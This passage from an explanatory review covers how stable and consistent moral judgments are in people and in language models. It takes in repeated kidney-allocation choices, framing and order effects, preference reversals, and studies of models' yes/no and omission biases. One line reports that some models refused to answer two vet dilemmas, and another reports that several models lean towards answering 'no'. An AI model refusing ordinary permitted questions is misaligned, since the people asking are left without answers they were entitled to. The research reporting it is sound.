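Here $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the two patients' values on feature $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight this person gives that feature. A computer finds the weights that best fit their answers.

Suppose a volunteer's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each year of waiting. Patient A would gain 10 years and has waited five, and patient B would gain 20 and has waited three. B's ten extra years of life and A's two extra years of waiting are each worth 1.0, so the scores are equal and the model predicts a 50% chance of choosing A. If A had waited seven years instead, A would be ahead by 1.0 and the predicted chance of choosing A would rise to 73%.

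For the contested pairs, a person's answers were more stable the further apart their two scores were, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The easy pairs showed no such relation because almost everyone gave the same answer to them every time. The researchers first scaled each person's weights to the same overall size. Without this step, the model gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently.

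This is partly circular, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including the repeated pairs. Someone who split their answers on a contested pair would pull their own weights towards a tie on it. *Moral Change or Noise?*, the larger follow-up, avoided the problem by estimating weights only from pairs that were not repeated, and it still found less stable answers where the scores were close. The link between close calls and instability therefore looks real, though no experiment has yet deliberately made a choice closer to test whether the same person's answers become less stable.

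This makes it harder to learn a person's moral weights from a survey. Easy pairs reveal little about the weights, because almost any sensible weights lead to the same answer. Close pairs are more informative, because a small change in the weights would change the choice, but a single answer is least reliable on those pairs. Boerstler and colleagues add that someone whose answers change may have a steady view that the two patients have equal claims, and may just pick a different one each time.

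### Did the answers change, or the person?

The repeated pairs were only a small part of what participants answered, so Boerstler and colleagues also used the other answers. They fitted a statistical model to the roughly 60 choices each person made in each session. They used two methods, and the figures here are from the random forest, which takes the most common answer from many small decision trees. They then used each model to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million of them in the second study, and counted how often the predictions from two of the same person's sessions matched.

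The resulting 80% is hard to interpret by itself, because 60 answers are too few to determine how anyone decides. The researchers therefore simulated a chooser who always followed the same rule. In the second study, this chooser gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, and broke ties by comparing elderly dependants, then years gained, then obesity and finally working hours. It answered the same questions as the real participants, and the researchers fitted models to its answers in the same way.

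| Average agreement between two models | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Simulated rule-follower, different sessions | 88% | 89% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |

Even a perfectly consistent chooser reaches only about 89% agreement, so more than half of the apparent 20% disagreement comes from too little data. The remaining gap of seven to nine points is statistically reliable, and Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions.

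That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. Unlike a real person, the simulated chooser always keeps the same rule and never makes a mistake. A volunteer whose weights stayed fixed for the two weeks but who wavered on close calls would also fall short of 89%. A better benchmark would be a simulated chooser with fixed weights and a realistic amount of randomness.

The comparison with the bottom row of the table understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The difference looks slight, which Boerstler and colleagues call surprising, but they fitted the models in that row to all of each person's sessions together. Those models therefore had up to ten times as much data as the single-session ones, and more data makes models less erratic.

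### Changing answers and changing weights

*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the kidney design on a larger scale, with eight patient features and three to five sessions about two days apart. Among the 404 people in its main results, response instability (the share of a person's answers that differed from their usual one) averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair of patients. It was lowest when nearly every feature favoured the same patient and higher when some features favoured each patient. People who based their choices on many features gave less stable answers than those who relied on one or two.

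The study then separated this from model instability, which is a change in the weights. The researchers fitted a model to each session, used it to predict answers to 10,000 random pairs, and measured how often the models from different sessions agreed, correcting for chance. The two kinds of instability usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A volunteer who always gives equal weight to children and waiting time may change their answer to a pair where the two cancel out. Another may gradually stop caring about alcohol and obesity but still give the same answers to all six repeated pairs every time, because none of them was ever close.

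The researchers split the sample near the middle on each measure, which gave four groups.

| | Steadier weights | Less steady weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Steadier answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Less steady answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

"Unstable" here means less stable than most of the other participants. Both groups with steadier answers came to rely more on their favourite feature as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they really thought, or they may have been tired of reading eight facts about each patient, and their choices would look the same either way. On one of three comparisons, these groups' choices also matched their own accounts least well, because they rated more features as important than their choices reflected. Very consistent choices may therefore come from a simpler rule than the one the person would endorse.

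The people who were unstable on both measures kept using many features and shifted weight between them. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports that this shift grew steadily over the sessions, but it calculates the shift by adding up the squared changes from one session to the next, so the total could not have fallen. The total would also grow if people's weights stayed fixed and the estimates of them were noisy.

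People with unstable choices were also harder for a computer to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The difference was 5 points with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that they trained on half of everyone's answers pooled together, though GPT-2 was less accurate than the small network for every group. Some of this gap is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer to a pair 80% of the time, a program that always predicts the same choice for that pair will be wrong at least 20% of the time.

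Timing provides better evidence that some people's views changed. For the group that was unstable on both measures, a network trained on one session usually did worse the more questions the person had answered since. Agreement between session models also fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. A constant level of noise would produce neither trend, but growing fatigue could produce the first by making later answers more careless. An AI system meant to follow a person's moral preferences should take account of a real change of view but ignore the effects of tiredness.

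Comparing repeats within a session with repeats between sessions could help separate wavering from a change of view. Both kidney projects collected both kinds of repeat, but their stability scores pool them.

### Memory and dropout

People who recognise a question may repeat their old answer, so the researchers tried to disguise the repeats. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the characters new names each week, and the kidney experiments shuffled the layout and mixed the six repeated pairs in with dozens of others. These steps probably help, but some participants may well have recognised a pair by its twentieth showing. If so, the true rate of wavering is higher than the reported one.

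Dropout probably works in the same direction. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, 82 people signed up, 52 answered enough questions to count, and 29 answered all of them. *Moral Change or Noise?* began with 1,410 people and kept the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five. People willing to compare kidney patients for 22 minutes at a time, over several sessions, are likely to be more patient and careful than those who gave up. Nobody knows how stable the other participants' choices would have been, or how the choices of doctors with real patients would compare.

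### Repeated runs of a language model

A language model has no memory of its earlier answer when it starts a fresh conversation, and it doesn't drop out of the study. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models a set of medical dilemmas. They tested seven of the models both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In each dilemma, two patients need the same scarce treatment, and one of them has smoked, drunk heavily or otherwise damaged their own health. Each model played a study participant and rated how responsible that patient was for the behaviour, for the illness and for missing out on treatment. The researchers ran every version of the story ten times in separate sessions.

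Hosseini and colleagues report the modal-response frequency, which is the share of the ten runs in which a model gave its most common rating. The median across models was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. They compare this with the chances of picking any given rating at random, which are 20% on a five-point scale and 14% on a seven-point scale. Those baselines are too low, for the same reason that a coin-tosser scores above 50% on stability. Among ten random answers, the most common one makes up about 38% on a five-point scale and 32% on a seven-point scale, which is still far below the models' figures.

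These percentages belong to a temperature of 1, which the researchers chose in order to encourage varied answers. A lower setting favours the likeliest rating more strongly, so the same models would probably have looked steadier at 0.1 with no change in their leanings. People have no such setting, so it would be a mistake to conclude from an 84% here and an 86% in the kidney experiments that models and people are about equally stable. (The model figures also come from rating scales with five or seven options, and the human ones from a choice between two.)

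Hosseini and colleagues based their main comparisons on averages for each configuration, because ten runs of one model are not ten independent participants. Treating them as independent would make small differences look far more certain than they are.

The models were also asked who should get the kidney, and could choose patient A, patient B or "decide randomly". Most configurations were very stable, picking the random option in nearly every run. About 29% of the people in the original human study also chose it. But the kidney experiments with repeated pairs had no random option, so a participant who thought two patients deserved an equal chance could express that view only by choosing A on some days and B on others.

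## Changing the wording, the order or the direction of the question

Experimenters can also change something that should not matter, such as the wording or the order of the cases, and see whether the answers shift by more than the noise floor. The answers of both people and language models often do. On the dilemmas that both have answered, though, one change shifted the models' answers but barely affected people's.

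### Lives saved and lives lost

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known test of wording, the disease problem, in 1981. Readers had to choose between two programs to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group saw the programs described in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
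| Certain program | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |
| Readers who chose the certain program | 72% | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so each program has the same outcome under both wordings. Because different people read the two versions, the share who would have switched programs could be anywhere from 50% to 94%.

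Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) similarly varied the wording of trolley-style dilemmas. One wording presented the act as saving the five and the other as killing the one, though every reader knew that both would happen. More people agreed to act under the "save" wording. They also cautioned that such effects were not always large and did not always appear.

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments covering almost 50,000 participants to find out how large these effects usually are. They used Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average answers under the two wordings divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Across experiments that gave each wording to a different group, $d$ was 0.50. On a two-option question where people are evenly divided overall, that corresponds to about 61% choosing an option under one wording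 and 39% under the other. Tversky and Kahneman's original result, converted the same way, is much larger, with a $d$ of about 1.2.

Even 0.50 is probably too high. Small experiments with weak results were rarer than expected, and many results lay just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published. When McDonald and colleagues used a standard correction that adds the apparently missing studies, 93 in this case, $d$ fell to 0.22, or about 55% against 45%. This figure is rough because the method attributes all of the lopsidedness in the results to missing studies, though real differences between experiments can also cause it. The evidence is also narrow, since 207 of the 243 effect sizes that they sorted by scenario came from the disease problem or a modified version of it.

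Some changes of wording matter less. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked people whether the acts in 15 stories were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". They were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, but the differences were small.

McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier review for treating a 20-point gap between two groups as evidence that about 80% of people's intuitions stay the same. This inference overlooks switches in opposite directions, which cancel out in the group totals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong avoided this problem by giving both versions of a dilemma to the same people. They tested four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Some of the switches in such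 a test would have happened without any change of wording, however, and philosophers disagree about how far such findings undermine moral intuition in general.

### Which case comes first

The order in which dilemmas are presented can change people's answers even when the wording stays the same. Petrinovich and O'Neill found an order effect in one series of dilemmas, which were all of the same kind, but no major effect in two other series.

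*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether such effects also appear in philosophers, many of whom have thought about trolley problems for years. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In random order, each person rated the switch case and either "Push", a version of the footbridge dilemma, or "Drop", in which a lever drops the victim into the trolley's path. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

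| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People who read about diverting the trolley first rated it mildly good, but people who had just judged a case of pushing or dropping someone rated it slightly bad. Order also changed how many people gave Push and Switch the same moral rating, from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when Push came first.

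Philosophers showed about the same order effects as the other academics, and the study was large enough to detect even a small difference. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. This shift was bigger than among the other philosophers, but with only 99 specialists, the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less affected by order.

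Reflection did not reduce the effect of order either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two cases equally (39% against 54%), but order affected their answers just as much.

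One reply is that order is relevant, because an earlier case can supply a reason for judging a later one differently. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man may notice that the lever also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly. Someone who reads about the lever first has not yet made that comparison. The shift would then reflect moral reasoning, and this could explain why judgments of Switch shift more than judgments of Push.

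The reply is less convincing for philosophers, 77% of whom already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. They should have had little to learn from reading one familiar case before another. If the reply is right, people should also end up with similar views once they have read both cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's evidence on this is mixed. In their 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first, against 46% after seeing Push first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance.

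The same participants also answered two versions of the disease problem, one about a disease and the other about a nuclear accident, with a different wording for each. The wording had a large effect on whichever problem came first. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. The effect had almost disappeared on the second problem, where about 60% chose the gamble under either wording, judging from the published odds ratios. Participants seem to have stuck with the kind of program they had just chosen, so someone who gives matching answers to both wordings may still have been swayed by the one they saw first.

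This pattern also counts against an objection to the disease problem. Mandel, whose argument Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss, suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain program really is better under the first wording than under the second. But if that explained the effect, the wording should have mattered just as much on the second problem as on the first.

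### Models that prefer to say no

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. They asked the models either to give advice or to answer as if they were participants. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing over acting, in dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall outcome.

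Omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing, can make answers inconsistent when doing nothing upholds a rule in one version of a story and breaks it in another. A person or model that does nothing in both versions has no consistent view about the rule.

In a second study, with nearly 500 people, Cheung and colleagues varied which course of action the question asked about. People did not lean towards either "yes" or "no". Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their decisions depended on how the question was phrased. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked if the surgeon should give the kidney to patient A and when asked if the surgeon should give it to patient B. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed both biases again in more everyday situations, and the human participants did not.

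Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments, which had relied on a single format, could not be upheld. Wasson and colleagues guarded against order effects by presenting their pairs of wrongs in both orders.

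### Four influences on one answer

A model might say "no" too often because of the word itself, because "no" comes last in "yes or no", or because the model tends not to affirm anything. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possibilities using 20 dilemmas, most of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials, and about 1.35 million answers at a temperature of 1. The ten models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 from Anthropic; GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI; and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Huang ran most of them with different amounts of written reasoning, which made 23 configurations. The main results leave out two dilemmas about a vet that some models refused to answer.

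Huang distinguishes four influences on an answer:

- stance, or which course of action the model favours;
- position, or which answer the prompt prints first;
- word, or a pull towards "yes" or "no" as such;
- verdict, or a pull towards affirming or rejecting whatever the question asks.

The first step is to ask each question in two directions, such as "Do you approve of giving the kidney to A?" and "Do you oppose giving the kidney to A?" Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model supports A when "yes" means support, and $p_-$ the probability that it supports A when "no" does. Then

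$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

Here $z$ measures the stance and $b$ measures the bias. Suppose a model says "yes" to the first question 30% of the time and "yes" to the second 20% of the time. Then $p_+$ is 0.3 and $p_-$ is 0.8, because "no" to the second question supports A. The stance is 0.1, a slight lean towards A, and the bias is −0.5, a strong pull towards "no". The bias also shows in the model's overall rate of "yes" answers, which is only 25%, whereas a consistent chooser says "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, for a rate of 50%.

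The second step is to change "Answer yes or no" to "Answer no or yes". In the usual order, "no" is both a particular word and the last option, so the two influences add together. In the reversed order they work against each other. If $b_1$ is the bias in the usual order and $b_2$ the bias in the reversed order, then

$$\text{word} = \frac{b_1 + b_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{b_1 - b_2}{2}.$$

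For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the two biases were −0.91 and −0.48. The word effect was therefore about −0.70, a strong pull towards "no", and the position effect was about −0.21, a weaker pull towards the last option. Both Gemini models instead favoured the first option in this test.

The word effect still combines any bias toward the word "yes" with any bias toward affirming. The third step therefore replaces the words with letters, as in "Answer A for yes or B for no". Huang varied which letter meant yes, which option came first, and whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". Averaging over all combinations cancels out any bias toward a letter or position and leaves the verdict effect.

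These are the shares of affirmative answers for two models without reasoning. A consistent chooser would score 50% in every row.

| Answer format | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | 5% | 46% |
| "no or yes" | 26% | 51% |
| Letters | 52% | 71% |

Sonnet 4.5's strong bias disappears when letters replace the words "yes" and "no", though its figures are less reliable than Luna's because fewer than half of its complete sets of answers were in a usable form. Luna looks almost unbiased in the yes/no formats and would pass an ordinary check with reversed questions. But with letters it affirms 71% of the time, whether the question asks about approval or opposition. Something in the yes/no format must have been offsetting this tendency.

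All 23 configurations showed at least one bias of some kind. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, 20 still did.

### Two ways to reverse a question

Huang's questions differ by a single word, "approve" or "oppose". Cheung and colleagues instead rewrote the question so that "yes" endorsed the other course of action. In the kidney case, the first method means asking whether the model opposes giving the kidney to A, and the second means asking whether the surgeon should give it to B.

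Neither method produces exact opposites, because a person may neither approve of an act nor oppose it, and may think both courses are wrong. Huang therefore used the second method to repeat the whole test on three models without reasoning. The table again shows the share of affirmative answers.

| Model and format | "Approve" or "oppose" | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, "yes or no" | 13% | 3% |
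| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "yes or no" | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, "yes or no" | 46% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, letters | 71% | 56% |

The rewritten questions made all three models more likely to say "no". Luna's tendency to affirm shrank so much that what remained could be due to chance, and a bias towards "no" appeared where the first method had found almost none. Huang therefore applies the 71% figure only to the approve/oppose method.

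A plausible reason is that "yes" means different things in the two methods. A model can express opposition to an act without recommending anything, but every "yes" to a rewritten question endorses a course of action. A model that avoids endorsing either course will answer "no" to both questions.

Random variation does not explain these differences. Some prompts were identical in both rounds, which took place a few days to four weeks apart. On those prompts, Haiku 4.5 changed 2.5% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 changed 1.2%, and Luna changed 14%. These changes largely cancelled out, so each model's average stance barely moved.

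### Biases near a tie

A bias in the format can change an answer only if the model is close enough to undecided. Huang measured how close by having the models rate how acceptable each of the two courses was, using 24 combinations of scale and wording. The difference between the two ratings, $\theta$, runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at a tie. The probability of choosing the first course is then

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right),$$

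where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The number $m$ is how far the format pushes the model, and $s$ is how gradually its answers change as one course becomes more acceptable than the other. Suppose both are 0.2. At a tie, reversing the question moves the probability from 73% to 27%. When $\theta$ is 0.8, it moves only from 99% to 95%.

People also waver most between kidney patients who seem about equal to them, but their answers vary in both directions, whereas a format bias pushes a model's answers consistently one way. A low bias score can mean either that the format has little effect on a model or that few of the dilemmas were close enough for it to change the answer. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning scored near zero although 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close for it, which is fairly good evidence that the format has little effect on it. Gemini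 3 Flash also scored near zero, but only three dilemmas were close for it, and the fitted statistical model suggests that two sizeable biases cancelled each other out.

Written reasoning reduced some but not all of these biases. It raised Sonnet 4.5's share of "yes" answers from 5% to roughly 40%. Luna's share hardly changed in the same format, but its share of affirmative answers in the letter format fell from 71% to 61%.

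Huang also removed the answer options, so the models answered in free text and two other models classified their decisions. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 responses, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. Across dilemmas, these decisions had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the acceptability ratings. The models therefore seem to have a fairly steady stance that the yes/no format can hide. But, as with repeated ratings, decisions can still reverse in close cases despite a high correlation.

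## Judging cases singly, side by side, by rating or by choice

A hospital could ask a volunteer to rate each kidney patient alone and then give the kidney to whoever scores highest, or it could show the volunteer two patients together and ask for a choice. The patients are the same either way, but people often favour one option under one method and its rival under another. This violates procedure invariance, the principle that preferences shouldn't depend on how people are asked for them. The usual explanation is that some facts are hard to weigh without something to compare them with.

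### Numbers that mean little alone

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment about hiring a programmer to work in KY, an unfamiliar computer language. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Among people who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered more money ($32,700) than those who saw the one with more experience ($26,800). People who saw both offered more to the one with more experience ($33,200) than to the one with better grades ($31,200).

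Evaluability is how easily someone can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. The participants' university graded on the same five-point scale, so they knew that 4.9 was excellent. They did not know whether 10 programs was a lot, but they could see that 70 was more. Hsee and colleagues add that evaluability also depends on what someone knows about the scale. Someone who knows only its neutral point can tell good values from bad ones, but will rate two good values about the same. Someone who also knows the best and worst possible values can distinguish those two good values.

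Suppose kidney patient A has two young children and would gain eight years of life, while B has no children and would gain twelve. The volunteer can judge the importance of the children right away, but may not know whether eight years is a good result for a transplant. Let the children be worth 2 points and each year 0.6 points, and let $e$ run from 0, when the volunteer cannot judge the years at all, to 1, when they count fully. A's lead over B is then

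$$2 - e \times 0.6 \times (12 - 8) = 2 - 2.4e.$$

If $e$ is 0.25 when the volunteer rates each patient alone, A leads by 1.4 points. If $e$ rises to 1 when the patients appear side by side, B leads by 0.4. The order reverses even though the volunteer cares about children and years as much as before.

### Direct and indirect killing

Landy and colleagues looked for such reversals in sacrificial dilemmas, in six studies with 719 participants. They paired a story in which someone kills one person directly and violently to save many with one in which someone kills one person indirectly, through a mechanism, to save a few.

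A conference poster on the project, Landy, Lemli and colleagues' *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives average ratings from 305 people. One group read only the direct killings, another read only the indirect ones, and a third read both versions of each story on the same page. Higher ratings mean people considered the act more right.

| | Direct killing, saves 100 | Indirect killing, saves 5 |
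|---|---|---|
| Judged separately | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Judged side by side | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The indirect killing led by 1.19 points when people judged the stories separately, and the direct killing led by 0.09 when they judged them together. Using a test from *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), the researchers found that the gap changed between the two modes, but a lead of 0.09 is too small to show that people preferred the direct killing. These figures are better evidence that a clear preference disappeared than that it reversed. Landy and colleagues also report the reversal in a study where the same people judged the stories both ways.

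People who read only one story may find 100 lives hard to evaluate, even though they can compare that number with the one person who dies. That comparison may only tell them that the act saves more people than it kills, which is true of both stories. Seeing the stories together also shows them that one act saves twenty times as many people as the other.

### Filling in a missing number

The other two reversals involve a method called matching. The experimenter leaves out one number and asks what number would make the two acts equally right. Suppose the indirect killing saves five people, and a participant answers that the direct killing would have to save 40. This implies that the participant considers the direct killing the better act if it saves 100, whereas an answer of 500 would imply the opposite.

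The poster reports how often people favoured the direct killing that saves 100, either openly or through the number they filled in.

| Participants | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 people, one method each | 60% | – | 92% |
| 93 people, one method each | – | 53% | 93% |
| 134 students, two sessions about two weeks apart | 54% | 52% | 86% |

The students all did the matching task in one session and either chose or rated in the other. Ordinary wavering over two weeks would change some answers in both directions, so it would not produce a net shift of about 33 points. Choosing and rating gave nearly the same results. The direct killing had a majority under all three methods, so only individual answers reversed, not the group's verdict.

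Another comparison on the poster involved 100 people and only direct killings. People said yes in an average of 4.0 of six stories when asked whether it was right to kill one person to save 50. When they were asked for the minimum number of lives saved that would make the killing right, their answers implied a yes in an average of 5.6 of the six.

But asking for a number assumes that some number is enough. Someone who thinks a violent killing is wrong whatever its benefits can't answer honestly, and if they type 20 to get to the next page, the researchers will record a willingness to kill that the person doesn't have. This is less of a problem for ordinary medical decisions, because almost everyone believes that some gain in survival could justify leaving a patient with eczema.

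### Survival against suffering

Lemli and Landy (2025) used decisions of that kind in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*. The abstract lists 500 participants, but the final samples of the three studies total 413. People read about nine pairs of treatment programs for a fictional cancer and judged which were more ethical to fund. In each pair, one program saved a larger share of patients and the other relieved a symptom, such as eczema or mouth sores.

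In the first study, 149 people each used one method. They favoured the program with better survival in 60% of pairs when choosing or rating, and in 85% when matching. In the second, 138 students used two methods at least 13 days apart. They favoured that program in 44% of pairs when choosing or rating and in 59% when matching, so the group's majority preference changed with the method.

Some of the students' switches may have been ordinary wavering. Averaged over the nine pairs, 29% of answers switched towards survival under matching and 17% switched the other way. If wavering explains all of the 17% and an equal share of the switches towards survival, the change of method explains the switches in only about 12% of answers, out of the 46% that switched. This estimate is rough because nobody answered the same question twice, so the rate of wavering is unknown.

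The third study compared separate and joint ratings. The 126 participants saw the programs either on successive pages or two to a page. Those who saw them on successive pages rated the two kinds of program about equally, while those who saw them side by side rated the program with better survival about one point higher. This change from indifference to a preference is a weaker result than a reversal. The true effect may be larger, since participants who saw the programs on successive pages could still remember earlier ones. About half of the original 249 participants failed a simple comprehension check, but Lemli and Landy got substantively the same results when they included them.

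Students who did better on a short reasoning test reversed slightly less often (a correlation of −0.25), and those who said they trusted their intuition reversed slightly more often (0.18). In the sacrificial dilemmas, only the correlation with trust in intuition appeared.

### Two runaway trains at once

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (2017), Barak-Corren and Bazerman combined two trolley cases in one scene. On one track, a runaway boxcar is heading for five workers, and a switch would drop a man through a trapdoor into its path. On another, a boxcar is heading for three workers, and a switch would divert it onto a side track where it would kill one. There is time to use only one switch.

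Dropping the man suits someone who wants the fewest deaths, since four people die in total, compared with six if the reader diverts the other boxcar and eight if the reader does nothing. Diverting the boxcar suits someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect and allows harm only as a side effect. Doing nothing suits someone who rejects all harmful action.

In the first experiment, with 300 people, 41% of those who saw only the drop case would use the switch, compared with 75% of those who saw only the divert case. Of the people who saw both, 45% chose to drop the man, 18% chose to divert the boxcar and 37% chose to do nothing.

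The fall from 75% to 18% exaggerates the change. Many people who would divert a boxcar would also drop the man, but in the combined scene they can do only one. If everyone willing to drop is also willing to divert, the separate answers imply that 41% want to save the most lives, 34% distinguish the two cases and 25% would never act. If nobody changes principle, the combined scene should produce the same three shares. The table applies this reasoning to the first experiment and to both versions of the second, which asked some people what they would do and others what they should do.

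| | Drop: expected, actual | Divert: expected, actual | Neither: expected, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 41%, 45% | 34%, 18% | 25%, 37% |
| Second, "would" | 41%, 43% | 46%, 23% | 13%, 34% |
| Second, "should" | 38%, 46% | 35%, 19% | 27%, 36% |

Support for diverting was about half of what was expected each time. Some of the lost support went to dropping the man, but more went to doing nothing. The expected figures are approximate because they come from separate groups of roughly 60 to 110 people.

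Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that people who see both cases look for a principle they can state, and that few can state the doctrine of double effect. They warn that the result may be "two opposite hardline camps". For example, ten people might all be willing to divert a boxcar but never to drop a man. After seeing the cases together, five might decide that saving more lives always justifies the harm, and five that it never does. Each person would then judge the two cases alike, but the group, which had agreed on both, would be split on both.

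A person can therefore become more consistent while the group becomes more divided, although the experiments support this only indirectly, because different people saw the separate and combined scenes and nobody's judgments were compared across the two. Calling the person "more consistent" also assumes that the two cases are morally alike, which anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect would deny.

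People who reject all harm may also hold that view less firmly than their choices suggest. In the second experiment, 62 people chose to do nothing. As their second choice, 37 of them chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert the boxcar. Some may have picked inaction to avoid a hard decision, while others may have thought both acts wrong but one less bad. In a third experiment, people judged how moral the two acts were, without the option of inaction. Judged separately, diverting the boxcar scored 6.0 out of 10 and dropping the man 5.0. People who judged the acts side by side leaned slightly towards dropping the man, by 0.45 on a scale that ran to 5 in each direction.

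### What is obligatory and what is impermissible

If only two actions are possible and they can't both be wrong, one is obligatory exactly when the other is impermissible. Koralus and Alfano (2016), in *Reasons-based moral judgment and the erotetic theory*, tested whether people's answers follow this rule. In their first experiment, 812 people read about a mother hiding with other townspeople from soldiers. If she keeps her hand over her crying baby's mouth, the baby will suffocate, and if she removes it, the soldiers will find and kill the townspeople. When asked which act was obligatory, 73.8% said keeping her hand there, but when asked which was impermissible, only 53.2% said removing it.

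Each option came with a list of considerations, which affected people's answers. A later experiment used six dilemmas, with and without such lists. In one, a governor must either pardon a young woman or let her serve 30 years for a crime that deserves five. With the lists, 75% said it was obligatory to grant the pardon, but only 56% said it was impermissible to deny it. Without them, the figures were 71% and 75%. Four of the six dilemmas showed a reliable gap between the two judgments with the lists, and none did without them, so people had not simply misunderstood the words "obligatory" and "impermissible".

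Koralus and Alfano think people use a reason only if it directly answers the question in front of them. The fact that smothering the baby would kill it is a direct reason to call the act impermissible. To use that fact when deciding what is obligatory, people have to take the extra step of ruling one option out and concluding that the other must be right. The layout of the lists may also have contributed. Participants read "Destroying a young woman's life" under the statement that denying the pardon was obligatory, although it gives little support to that statement.

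The method of asking can also shift these judgments. In *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) asked 115 people how strongly they believed that direct and indirect killings were forbidden, permissible or required. The kind of killing they held the stronger belief about depended on whether they answered by choosing, rating or filling in a missing number.

### Which answer to trust

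Joint evaluation is clearly better when one option beats the other on everything that matters. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged dinnerware sets separately valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than one that contained the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who judged the sets side by side preferred the larger one. Joint evaluation can also reduce prejudice. Barak-Corren and Bazerman describe a hiring experiment in which people who judged candidates one at a time favoured men for mathematical tasks and women for verbal ones, while people who compared candidates directly chose based on performance.

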